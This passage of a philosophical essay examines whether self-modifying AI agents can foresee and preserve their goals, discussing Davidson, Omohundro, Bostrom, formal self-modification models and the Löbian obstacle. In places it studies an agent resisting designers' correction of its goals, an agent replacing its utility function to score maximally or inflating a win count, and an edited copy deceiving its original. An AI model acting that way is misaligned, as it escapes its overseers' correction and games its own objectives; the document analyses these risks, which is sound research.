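That calculation would be hard. The role of the belief about milk is defined partly in terms of a desire for fresh milk, whose role is defined in terms of further beliefs, so the agent would have to find states for all the roles at once, as in solving a large set of simultaneous equations. Several solutions may fit a damaged or half-rebuilt mind about equally badly. Davidson would add that choosing between them means asking which makes the agent most reasonable, and he denies that physics can answer this. Functionalists who think it can are rejecting the premise that Roden took from Davidson, but they haven't shown that Roden's conclusion fails to follow from it.

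Filling the role may also not be enough to have a belief. In *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, Kim argues that it would be incoherent to deny beliefs to a system that was functionally and behaviourally indistinguishable from us. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that philosophers have already described cases that seem to contradict this. One is Christopher Peacocke's Martian marionette, a body controlled remotely from Mars. Another, which the reviewer offers more tentatively, is Ned Block's "Blockhead", a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table. If such things have no beliefs, an agent might keep all its habits and no longer have any beliefs. But an agent that only wants to know whether the dairy will get its money doesn't have to settle this.

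### What supervenience guarantees

If the agent can't calculate the result, it may hope to stay safe by making only small edits. Supervenience, Davidson's principle that nothing changes mentally without changing physically, seems at first to support this hope. To see why it doesn't, suppose that someone could measure how far apart two agents x and y are physically, d_P(x, y), and mentally, d_M(x, y). Supervenience says only that

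d_P(x, y) = 0 → d_M(x, y) = 0

A cautious editor would need something more like continuity. For any mental change that it was willing to put up with, there would have to be some size of physical change small enough to stay within it:

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that d_P(x, y) < δ → d_M(x, y) < ε

The first formula doesn't entail the second. Even the second would be of little use unless the agent also knew how small δ had to be.

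Davidson compares the mental and the physical with truth and syntax. In a formal language rich enough to express some mathematics and describe its own sentences, two sentences with exactly the same form can't differ in truth value. Yet Alfred Tarski proved that no description in terms of form picks out all and only the true sentences. The size of a change in form is also a poor guide to its effect on truth. Deleting the word "no" from "the inspector found no sign of cruelty at the dairy" makes a true report false, whereas translating the whole report into Finnish changes every word and leaves it true. The physical size of an edit is probably just as poor a guide to its effect on a mind. A tiny cut might end a belief, and Fodor's automata suggest that a complete change of materials might end none.

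Davidson warns against pressing this comparison too far, since he has no proof like Tarski's for the mental. Even within its limits, the comparison doesn't entirely support Roden's view. Mathematicians recognise many truths by proving them, and they can check a proof by its form alone. So one can have a reliable partial test without having a test that sorts every case. Davidson gives the agent no partial test for its beliefs, but the lack of a complete test doesn't imply that the agent is ignorant about every case.

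Kim also objects that supervenience is either weak or reductive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Davidson came to accept the weak version. On that version, physical twins in the actual world are also mental twins, but if the laws of nature or the past had been different, the same physical state might have come with different beliefs or none. This is a problem for an agent comparing ten possible edits on paper. It will make at most one of them, so it wants to know what it *would* believe after each of the others, and weak supervenience does not cover states that nothing is ever in. The agent can avoid this problem by actually putting something into those states.

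### Trying the edit on a copy

The agent could build an exact duplicate of itself, make the edit on the duplicate, and prevent the duplicate from editing itself further. It could then interpret the duplicate as it would a stranger. For Davidson, such interpretation begins with finding out which sentences the stranger holds true, or wishes were true. The agent can ask the duplicate about dairies, and offer it cheap milk from the cruel one to see what it does. If the duplicate seems to have the intention, the agent makes the same edit on itself.

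The agent works out the copy's beliefs by interpreting its behaviour, which Davidson thinks possible. It then reasons from the copy to itself on the basis of their physical likeness, for which weak supervenience is enough. (If the mental depends on the physical only other things being equal, as Davidson once suggested, this second step is a little less secure.) Neither step infers a belief from a description of a brain, so the lack of psychophysical laws doesn't prevent the prediction. Roden's claim that "there could be no evidence" that a belief would survive an edit is therefore wrong about any agent that can run this test. His worry about interpreting hyperplastic agents doesn't apply either, because the copy doesn't rebuild itself between observations.

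A careful agent would save the edited state and start each trial from there, because a question about the dairy might prompt the copy to form again the intention it had lost. It would also put the same questions to an unedited copy. If both copies accept the cheap milk, the edit is probably not the reason.

When the agent edits itself, it has already watched the test, which the copy had not done when it was edited. The two are therefore no longer exactly alike, and supervenience covers only exact matches. The agent could avoid this problem by restoring its earlier state and having a machine carry out the edit, or by retiring and letting the tested copy take its place. Otherwise, it must assume that remembering the test makes no difference to its views about dairies, which is a rough generalisation, though about as safe as one can be.

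The agent may be unable to run the test. Roden's definition gives it the power to change itself, which isn't the power to build a second agent, and an agent that edits itself every few seconds would have no time to interview a copy. An agent that cares about how cows are treated might also have a moral objection to the test, because a successful interpretation would show that the copy has beliefs and desires of its own, and the agent may be about to switch it off.

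The copy may not be honest either. It shares the original's memories up to the moment of duplication, so it remembers the plan to run a test. If the edit has given it new aims, it may want the original to adopt them too, and will then have a reason to say whatever the original hopes to hear. The agent could delete the copy's memory of the plan, but it would need to check the effects of that edit too.

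Even with an honest copy, some states will hardly ever show. The agent may have an intention about what to do if the dairy changes hands, or a belief that would matter only in a fire. Say that a lost attitude makes a difference in one situation in ten thousand. If the agent tries the copy in a thousand situations picked at random, its chance of missing the loss is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1000 ≈ 0.90

The agent can do far better by staging a fire, but only if it thinks to test for fires. It is most likely to miss attitudes it has never put into words. And because Davidson thinks interpretation is never finished, later evidence could overturn even a confident verdict, as it did for Tom and the room called Mars.

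A test in artificial surroundings has another limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, Davidson also held that what a person's words and thoughts are about depends on things outside their body. The copy has never visited the dairy, but it inherited its thoughts from an agent that had, so at first it is presumably thinking about the same place. After several years in a laboratory with a model dairy, this would be less clear. Physical likeness therefore doesn't guarantee that the copy and the agent have the same thoughts, unless their surroundings and histories are also alike in the ways that matter.

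### Whether a changing design outruns its regularities

Roden would reply that the agent is protean and may change so much that its log is no longer a good guide to it. In the abstract of his paper, he says that generalisations about its future states "could always be defeated" by an edit. But this only describes what the agent can do. A man can sell his house at any time, but his friends still know where to send a birthday card, and they will be wrong only if he actually sells.

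James Woodward's work on explanation in the less basic sciences supports this answer. He argues that a generalisation can be invariant even if it has exceptions or holds only for a limited time, and that invariance comes in degrees. The generalisation "Cuts of this kind spare my intentions" might still hold if the agent speeds up its processors or adds memory, but fail if it lets one group of cells serve many memories at once. If the agent has copies to experiment on, it can look for the point at which the generalisation fails before reaching that point itself.

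The agent can then choose how often to redesign itself. Suppose that each major redesign makes its log worthless, and that building another as good takes a thousand trials at one an hour, or about six weeks. An agent that redesigns itself every month will never have a log that good, but one that does so once a year will have one most of the time. Running the trials on many copies at once would shorten the wait. Roden has found a real conflict between rapid redesign and foresight, but the agent can decide how much of one to give up for the other. His conclusion holds for agents that always choose speed, which the definition of hyperplasticity does not require.

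### A policy of leaving some parts alone

The agent can count on its design staying the same until Friday only if it expects to leave the design alone. Presumably it expects this because that is its policy. But a policy is an intention, and on Roden's premises an edit could remove it. A harmless-looking adjustment to its sense of taste on Wednesday might delete its policy of not touching the memory system. The agent could adopt a second policy of leaving alone whatever parts of its brain hold the first, but it would then need a third to protect the second, and so on without end.

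This regress is less serious than it looks, because intentions ordinarily last until there is a reason to drop them. Someone who has given up drinking could abandon her resolution, but she doesn't need an endless series of further resolutions to keep it for a week. Between edits, the agent is no worse off than she is, since its policies are in special danger only when it makes an edit.

A single policy can cover a whole series of edits if it also applies to itself. The agent might resolve to make no edit until it has tested whether the edit preserves everything on a certain list, and include that resolution on the list. Before each edit, it would then check, perhaps on a copy of itself, that the edited agent would still require these tests.

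This gives the agent good odds but not a guarantee. If each tested edit has at most a chance ε of removing the policy unnoticed, the chance that the policy is still in force after n edits is at least

(1 − ε)^n

which shrinks towards nothing as n grows. The agent can keep the total risk down by testing more strictly each time. For example, if it allows a risk of 0.6 per cent for the first edit and 0.6/n² per cent for the nth, the risks add up to less than 1 per cent however long it goes on. By the same reckoning as for the thousand cuts, it would need about 500 clean trials before the first edit, 200,000 before the twentieth and 500 million before the thousandth. This also assumes that the tests have no blind spot in common, and an attitude that shows only in a fire would escape all of them if nobody ever thought of fires. An agent that means to go on editing for a very long time can't keep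 this up, though one that plans a few dozen careful edits perhaps could.

The agent could also enforce the policy physically, by installing a lock that blocks every change to a certain region of its brain, including the part that contains the lock. Roden allows the agent to predict physical outcomes, so it can check, without predicting its own intentions, that an edit would leave the lock in place. But holism limits how much the lock can protect. If the agent alters enough of what surrounds the cells that now carry the belief about milk, they may no longer amount to that belief, even though the cells themselves haven't changed.

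If nothing the agent does can open the lock, the agent can't change part of itself and is no longer hyperplastic. If the agent can open it, whether the locked region stays unchanged depends on whether the agent will go on wanting it to.

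## The view that a rational agent will protect its goals when it edits itself

Omohundro (2008) made the well-known argument in *The Basic AI Drives* that a rational agent would choose to keep such a lock closed, at least on the part of its brain that holds its goals. Roden took the idea of the hyperplastic agent from this essay, but concludes that such an agent could not foresee which of its aims would survive an edit, whereas Omohundro expects it to take great care to keep them.

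### Judging a new goal by the old one

Omohundro counts anything as an intelligent system if it has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk based on the essay, treats a change to the system's own software or hardware as another such action, but one with unusually lasting effects. A better algorithm will help the system for the rest of its existence, but a change that subtly alters its goal could make it behave badly, by its current standards, for just as long. His example is an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. The changed agent would burn books willingly, but if the agent foresaw the change while it still loved books, it would object to the burning and refuse the change.

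Omohundro puts this in terms of a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as possible. He relies on a theorem from economics that an agent either behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function or is open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep buying tickets without ending up better off. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to look for such faults in itself and remove them, if this doesn't take too many resources, until it behaves like the rational agent of economic theory. It will then protect its utility function, because "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility", and not some other utility. He calls this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless something explicitly counteracts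 it.

Omohundro expects the agent to study itself in detail before changing anything, because a mistake would be so harmful. He does not assume that it already knows what its edits will do. He also expects it to state its goals clearly. Its designers may have buried the goal in a complicated algorithm, and the agent will realise that later versions of itself will want to make edits too. Those versions need to know exactly what the present goal is if their edits are to serve it. This matters for Roden's argument because a utility function stored in a known place could go on the Agenda, Roden's list of what the agent wants its edits to achieve or avoid. The agent can check by physical means alone whether the stored function is still there.

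Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because the utility function is itself a physical thing. An agent whose peculiar goal is to maximise the time for which its stored utility function has the value zero should overwrite the function. If the function takes up a lot of storage, the agent might delete portions that it never expects to use. The third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman and finds more interesting, is that an agent might add a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even if retaliating leaves it worse off, and then show others that it has done so. Retaliation would be wasteful by the agent's old standards, but the agent never has to retaliate if the threat works.

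He also considers whether such an agent would cheat. A chess robot presumably keeps a count of the games it has won, and it could increase that number without playing. Doing so would serve its goal if the goal is to maximize the count, but not if the goal is to win games. So an agent may keep its goal perfectly and still not do what its builders wanted.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the argument "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. The argument doesn't apply to goals that are only means to something else. An agent that boycotts a dairy because it cares about cows should drop the boycott if it learns that the boycott makes the cows' lives worse. Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is in a sense more basic than survival for software agents, which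 can copy themselves and switch bodies. If an agent's only aim is to protect cows, it may not mind being switched off as long as something else with the same aim takes over.

Bostrom's list of exceptions overlaps with Omohundro's and includes the resources needed to store or process a goal. He adds that an agent might change its goals to win the trust of others, who may refuse to deal with it unless they can verify that it has adopted keeping promises as a final goal. Others may also care which goals the agent has, and it may want to please or frustrate them. Finally, the agent may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. In a footnote, he mentions a case closer to Roden's concerns. An agent that changes its basic picture of what the world contains may have to translate its old goals into the new terms. If it used to think in terms of cows and now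 thinks in terms of particles, it has to work out which arrangements of particles to protect.

These exceptions all concern agents that have some reason to change their goals. An agent could also change its goals by accident, and Bostrom acknowledges this risk in one special case. He writes that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit the person's motives, but that its goals could easily become corrupted during the copying or later enhancement. The argument for goal preservation gives this mind a reason to be careful but no way to identify which enhancements are safe.

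### Actions that choose the next agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics to find out when it fails. In their model an agent and its surroundings take turns. The agent acts, and then it receives a percept, which is whatever it observes next. A policy is a complete rule that tells the agent what to do after any history of actions and percepts. The agent also has beliefs about which percepts are likely to follow which actions, and a utility function u that scores each history between 0 and 1. The total it tries to maximise is

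u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + ...

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the scores at successive steps. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

So far this is a standard model, in which an agent's actions affect only the world outside it. Everitt and colleagues give every action a second part:

action at step t = (what the agent does in the world, the policy it will follow at step t + 1)

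An agent that picks its current policy again does not change itself. If it picks another, that policy determines its next action, including its next edit. In a second version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function, and the later agent does whatever scores best by that function. In the first version, the agent picks a name for a policy, because there are too many policies for each to be part of an action. The names could be the texts of computer programs, for example, with a fixed rule that matches each program to the policy it produces.

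What the agent does with this power depends on how it values an action. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways, which in slightly simplified form are

hedonistic: expected value of [ next u + γ × (future under the present policy) ]

ignorant: expected value of [ present u + γ × (future under the present policy) ]

realistic: expected value of [ present u + γ × (future under the next policy) ]

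The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface, and that gets a reward for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function, by typing a command, with one that gives every situation the top score of 1. They prove that making such a replacement is optimal for a hedonistic agent, since it guarantees the highest possible total. The result doesn't depend on the hedonistic agent's mistake about which policy it will follow, because it also holds for a version that predicts this correctly. After the replacement, the agent has no reason to play good chess. It may care only about surviving to keep getting its score, which could make it hard to stop, or it may not mind being switched off.

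The ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but expects to keep acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that it is therefore indifferent between all edits. One of their examples of self-modification is a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. An ignorant rover might consider the time lost in the collision, but not how badly the damaged computer would drive afterwards.

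The realistic agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but it correctly takes into account that its next policy will choose its later actions. It would not change the chess command, because an agent content with any position would play worse, which is a loss by its present standards. The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function.

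To prove this, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a next policy that would do worse after some possible percept. The agent assigns every possible percept a nonzero probability, so adopting this policy has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the old one, and an optimal agent won't adopt it. Any policy it does adopt must therefore act optimally at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to each step after that. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved that at least one optimal policy never edits itself. His result gives weaker assurance because it also holds for ignorant agents, which may still wreck themselves.

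The theorem protects the agent's conduct, but not necessarily its utility function. A realistic agent could replace its function with another that recommends the same actions. Everitt and colleagues observe that, in the standard model without edits, any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following it. An agent that boycotts the dairy for the sake of the cows could therefore have a successor that boycotts it to follow its instructions. The boycott would continue, but someone who asked whether the original desire had survived would probably say no. The guarantee is also limited to situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a later policy may be disastrous in a situation that should never arise.

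A realistic agent could also be undesirable. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant it to learn its goals gradually, it may edit itself to stop learning, since learning more would change its current goals. It may also stop exploring its surroundings when exploring would set back those goals.

### Where the model assumes foresight

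The realistic agent selects an edit by selecting its result. The action *is* "follow this policy next", so the agent can't intend one policy and end up with another. Roden's agent selects a physical change and would still have to work out what sort of agent that change would produce. One could write the missing step as a function F:

F(physical edit) = the policy that the edited agent will follow

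Everitt and colleagues don't need such a function for physical edits, because the fixed rule that matches names with policies serves the same purpose, and the agent knows the rule. If the names are programs, knowing the rule means knowing what each program will do after every possible history, which is much harder than reading the program.

They acknowledge this assumption in their conclusion, where they write that the agent "knew the self-modifying consequences of its actions" and that future work should replace this with an ability to learn about them. They also say that Omohundro's drive is effective only if the agent can anticipate the results of its edits and knows that it should judge them by its current utility function. Roden denies that his agent can anticipate the results when they are beliefs and desires. His argument is compatible with the theorem because, if he is right, his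 agent doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

The theorem may still seem to hold under a little uncertainty. Suppose the agent knows only the probabilities of the policies an edit might install. The value of the edit is then an average of the values of those policies, and none of them can be better than the optimal policy the agent already has. The agent will therefore turn down any edit with some chance of a worse result. The theorem would fail if the agent confidently mistook a harmful edit for a harmless one.

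But this reply works only because a perfectly rational agent gains nothing by editing itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that at least one optimal policy never edits the agent. They mention that an edit might speed up the agent's computations, but in their model computation takes no time. Omohundro's agents edit themselves because they can still improve, so they have to weigh the improvement against the risk to their goals.

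### An illustration of the risk

The following numbers are invented. By its present goals, an agent's future is worth 100 if it makes no edit. An edit that goes well adds 20, and an edit that destroys the goal leaves a future worth only 10. If p is the chance of losing the goal, the edit is worth making when

120(1 − p) + 10p > 100

which means that p must be below 20/110, or about 18 per cent. An agent that cares a great deal about its goal should therefore accept quite a large risk of losing it. At a risk of 1 per cent the edit has an expected value of 118.9, and refusing it would be a mistake by the agent's own standards.

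Now suppose the agent makes 100 such edits, each with an independent 1 per cent risk. The chance that the goal survives them all is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

so it is more likely than not that the goal will be gone by the end, although each risk was far below 18 per cent. One might think that a sensible agent would see this coming and stop early. That depends on how much the edits are worth. If every successful edit adds another 20, the agent has more to lose each time, and the acceptable risk falls. After k successful edits it is

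20 / (110 + 20k)

The acceptable risk per edit stays above 1 per cent until the agent has made 95 edits. The expected value of making all 95, calculated at the start, is about 776, compared with 100 for making none, even though the goal has only a 38 per cent chance of surviving. An agent that knows the odds and plans the whole series by its present goals would therefore make all 95 edits. If each edit added only 0.2, the acceptable risk would be about 0.2 per cent, so the agent should refuse even the first edit at a risk of 1 per cent.

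An agent that judges edits by its present goals will not always preserve those goals. It preserves them in the model of Everitt and colleagues because edits bring no benefit there. When edits are valuable enough, an agent that reasons as Omohundro describes can choose a course that will probably destroy its goal, because the unlikely futures in which the goal survives are so good.

The agent also needs a way to estimate p, and on Roden's view it has none once its design has changed. But an agent that maximises expected utility has to act on some probability, even without good evidence for one. If it gives its goal a 50% chance of surviving, the first edit has an expected utility of 65, compared with 100 for doing nothing. A hyperplastic agent that protected its goals as Omohundro expects, and was as unable to foresee the effects of its edits as Roden claims, would therefore rarely edit itself.

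Exceptions would arise when doing nothing is also bad. If the agent expects someone to destroy it soon, so that its future without the edit is worth only 15, the same improvement of 20 justifies any risk below 80 per cent.

### When the agent makes mistakes

Everitt and colleagues assume an agent that always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps their model but relaxes this assumption. It distinguishes agents that optimise imperfectly from agents that have imperfect knowledge.

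An agent with imperfect optimisation may choose an action that falls short of the best one by up to some amount ε. Tětek and colleagues prove that if such an agent can edit itself, the expected value that the agent at step t gives up, compared with the original agent in the same situation, may be as large as

ε / γ^(t − 1)

up to the point where it has lost everything there is to lose. The bound comes from discounting. A loss of size δ at step t counts for only γ^(t − 1) × δ at the start, so an agent that tolerates a small shortfall now will also tolerate a huge one far enough in the future. It can hand over to a much worse successor without exceeding its tolerance. An agent that can't edit itself goes on making mistakes of the same size.

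Imperfect knowledge has a much milder effect. Suppose the agent always finds the best action by its own lights, but its utility function differs from the correct one by up to ε in each situation. The most it can lose is

2ε / (1 − γ)

however long it runs. Tětek and colleagues find similar fixed limits for agents with inaccurate beliefs about the world and for agents that discount the future too heavily.

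Suppose γ = 0.99, so that the highest possible value is 100. An error of 0.01 in the utility function can reduce the agent's value by at most 2, both at the first step and at the thousandth. An imperfect optimiser that also loses at most 2 at the start could have lost all 100 by about step 390. With heavier discounting this happens sooner. If γ = 0.9, an optimiser with the same initial loss of 2 per cent could lose everything before step 40.

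These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every imperfect optimiser will do this badly. They also point out that the total loss, discounted as the agent discounts it, is never more than ε. But the deterioration matters to someone who cares about the distant future and gave the agent a discount factor only to make its calculations manageable.

Their result offers little reassurance about Roden's agent, even though that agent's trouble seems to be a lack of knowledge. They define knowledge as three things: the utility function, the discount factor, and beliefs about what the agent will perceive after each action. They take the rule that determines which policy an edit installs from Everitt and colleagues, and assume that an agent's beliefs about its percepts don't depend on how it has edited itself. An agent in their model is therefore always right about which policy an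 edit will give it, even if it is wrong about the weather or about what its designers wanted.

This explains why errors of knowledge don't build up in their model. Each later version of the agent still chooses the best action according to nearly correct knowledge, and no version will install a successor that it expects to do worse. Without the assumption that edits turn out as planned, a version that reasons perfectly might still install a bad successor by mistake. Such an agent is more like their imperfect optimiser, which they define by how far its choices fall short, whatever the cause. So if Roden is right, the result about compounding is the more relevant of the two to his agent. Even that result may understate the problem for his agent, because it assumes that the initial shortfall is small, and Roden gives no reason to expect this.

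Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew about its own imperfection would be more reluctant to edit itself. They doubt that this knowledge would necessarily help, because the agent would make the same sort of mistakes when thinking about its imperfection.

### Whose values should judge the edit

Omohundro assumes that the agent should judge an edit by the goals it has when it makes the decision. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that goal preservation follows from this. According to the paper, an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to its goals. Before the change it was pursuing the goal, and after the change it no longer has the goal, so it is not irrational at any time.

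A critic in an online discussion of the paper answers with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight and never finish. The critic says that Marian is irrational when she decides against the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it. The paper's reply is that rationality about means doesn't forbid people to set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have when they fail.

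Another participant puts the disagreement into symbols. Let V₀ be what the agent values now, V₁, V₂ and so on what it will value later, and s₁, s₂ and so on the states of the world at those times. An agent might maximise either of

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + ...

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + ...

The first agent will protect its goals if it can. The second would like to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve, like the hedonistic chess player. A co-author of the paper replies that they don't predict that an AI would do this, and that goal abandonment "need not satisfy anything". They claim only that instrumental rationality by itself doesn't rule it out, and they accept that a superintelligence might preserve its goals for other reasons.

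The critic seems right about Marian. She wants the wall to be blue, and a blue wall on Wednesday would satisfy that desire even if she no longer cared by then. When an agent's goal is about the world in this way, losing the goal is an obstacle to achieving it, just as running out of paint would be. But the paper is right that not every goal has to be like this. Someone may want cake on her birthday only if she still likes cake then, and she loses nothing if her tastes change first. Omohundro's conclusion therefore holds for agents that rank whole futures by their present goals. For such agents it is close to true by definition, and Everitt and colleagues themselves call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological". Whether the agents people build will be of this kind is an empirical question.

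Philosophers who write about major life choices raise a different challenge. Bostrom notes that people sometimes willingly change what they value. A couple who decide to have a child may not care much for children but expect to love their child for its own sake. He suggests that parenthood might serve a further goal of theirs, such as becoming people who care about someone else in that way. If so, the couple are still deciding on the basis of their present goals.

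Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the later parents a say of their own. He wrote the book after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. His present values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might endorse adopting. He argues that in such a case he should treat himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values, and choose by a weighted average of those values. Leaving out past selves, the value of an edit would be

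w × (its value by present goals) + (1 − w) × (its value by later goals)

where w is the weight of the present self. For Omohundro w is 1.

To continue the invented example, suppose that without an edit the agent's goals stay the same, and its future is worth 100 by those goals. The edit would replace its concern for cows with a love of cheap milk, giving a future worth 10 by its present goals but 150 by its new ones. If both sets of goals have equal weight, the edit is worth 80, and the agent should still refuse. It should accept only if its present goals have less than about 36 per cent of the weight. Giving weight to later goals therefore needn't lead an agent to abandon its present ones, although its present goals are no longer enough on their own to rule out an edit.

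The calculation makes the questionable assumption that the agent can measure satisfaction by both sets of goals on one scale. The calculation also gives the agent a reason to create easily satisfied successors. If the new utility function gives every outcome the highest score, the later self will fully approve of the edit. Pettigrew discusses a similar worry that Paul and Sunstein raised about nudges, small interventions that steer people's decisions. If a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, the person may approve of the nudge afterwards only because of that change. Pettigrew accepts that later approval is then often a poor test and looks for another, using his own account of how to choose between selves. An agent that can write its own utility function needs another test even more than people do, since it can produce as much later approval as it likes.

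Pettigrew's rule also requires more foresight than Omohundro's. To judge an edit by its present goals, the agent has to predict what its successor would do and decide how much it likes the result. To give weight to the successor's goals, it must also predict what the successor would want, a kind of prediction Roden thinks it can't make. People deciding whether to have children are better placed, because many others have made the same change and can describe how their values shifted. An agent adopting a design that nothing has had before has no such accounts to rely on, unless it first tries the edit on a copy.

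## Writing the goal down as code and proving that it survives

Roden allows a hyperplastic agent to plan its edits in terms of states it can reliably infer from its physical make-up. A utility function stored as code seems to be such a state. Suppose the agent with the milk memories has a file that scores every possible outcome by how the dairy's cows fare, and a planner that picks whichever action should lead to the highest score. The agent can check, bit by bit, that an edit leaves the file unchanged.

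Keeping the file unchanged isn't enough, because an edit could alter the planner so that it picks the lowest score or never opens the file. The agent needs to know that the edited system as a whole will still act on the file. We can sometimes prove this mathematically for a computer program, because what a program does follows from its code and inputs as long as the hardware runs it faithfully. Davidson's denial of psychophysical laws doesn't rule out such a proof, because inferring output from code requires no mental concepts. So before each edit, the agent could try to prove that its successor will go on serving the function in the file.

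### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents like this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They call an agent "tiling" if it will approve building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the design repeats from one generation to the next like the pattern on a tiled floor.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a simple agent of this sort. It has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component called the suggester, which it doesn't fully trust. The suggester may propose another action a, but only together with a formal proof, from some set of axioms T, that

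expected utility of a ≥ expected utility of the default

The agent checks the proof and takes action a if the proof is valid. Otherwise it falls back on the default. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a careless or even malicious suggester can do no harm as long as everything T proves is true. T might be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. An edit is also an action, so it needs a proof too.

Now suppose the suggester proposes a faster suggester. The successor would have the same file and the same rule about proofs, so the edit looks obviously safe. But the agent can't prove this by going through the successor's future actions one at a time, because a faster suggester is useful only if it will think of things that the present agent hasn't thought of. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff a "Vingean Principle", according to which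 a good theory of trust must allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do. The agent has to argue in general terms:

1. The successor will depart from its default only if it has a proof from T that the action is at least as good.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore any such action will be at least as good as the default.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. The agent's designers accepted the second line when they chose T, but the agent acts only on proofs from T, so it would have to prove the second line from T.

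### Löb's theorem

Let T ⊢ φ mean that T proves the statement φ, and let □φ be the statement, in T's own language, that φ has a proof from T. (T can express this because proofs are finite strings of symbols, and arithmetic can represent such strings by numbers.) Löb's theorem is

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

T can prove "if φ has a proof from T, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ. This may seem surprising, since anyone who uses T as a guide to the truth presumably accepts all such conditionals.

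To apply the theorem to the agent, let G(b) mean that the successor's doing b would be at least as good as its default. If the successor does something other than the default, the agent knows from the code that □G(b) holds for that action. It wants to conclude that G(b) holds too. Since it doesn't know which action this will be, it needs

T ⊢ (□G(b) → G(b)) for every action b that is open to the successor

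By Löb's theorem, it follows that

T ⊢ G(b) for every action b that is open to the successor

The agent would therefore already have to prove that every action open to its successor is at least as good as the default. One of those actions might be to order a tanker of milk from the cruel dairy. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, T would be proving that the default is the worst policy. If T proves only truths, it doesn't prove that. So the agent can't prove the second line of its argument and turns the edit down, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

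The case where φ is "0 = 1" may make the result less surprising. Here "if 0 = 1 has a proof from T, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that T is consistent, and Gödel had already shown that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The agent can't use this argument even to approve an exact copy of itself, so the problem doesn't depend on how different the successor is. Nor does it depend on missing information about how the successor works, which is what Roden's agent lacks, since this agent may have read every line of the code.

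### The button that nobody presses

We can't solve this problem by giving the agent an extra axiom stating that whatever its own axioms prove is true. By Gödel's result, the enlarged set of axioms would be inconsistent, so it would prove everything, including that terrible edits are safe. Fallenstein and Soares give an example of how such an agent could go wrong that doesn't mention set theory.

In the procrastination paradox, an agent wants a certain button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in the same situation at the next step, with the same code. The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, at the next step it will either press it or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it does nothing. It reasons the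 same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

The agent's code never changes, and at every step the agent wants the button pressed as much as it did at the start. It fails because each version relies on the next to press it. So proving that the goal will survive in the successor's code is not enough. The agent also needs a guarantee that some version will act on the goal.

An agent that uses plain ZFC can't complete the reasoning about the next step, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as how the procrastination paradox is solved in ZFC, and warn that any way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

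### Partial solutions

One solution, which Fallenstein and Soares take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, is to give the agent stronger axioms than its successor. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with the added axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then trust a successor that uses T₆. But that successor can trust only one that uses T₅, and after seven edits the agent is left with T₀ and can't trust any further successor. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would only postpone this, and it is odd for an agent that is trying to improve itself to weaken its axioms with every edit.

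Fallenstein found a more promising infinite sequence of theories, all of which prove only truths. Each theory can prove the next one reliable, but only for statements of the form "for every number n, such-and-such holds of n", where a computer could check each case. If the surroundings are computable, "at no time up to day n does the agent buy from the cruel dairy" is a suitable case. "The dairy will close one day" and "someone will press the button eventually" don't have the right form. Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of expected utilities can have it if the agent discounts later rewards. The discount also means that putting off the button now reduces the value of pressing it.

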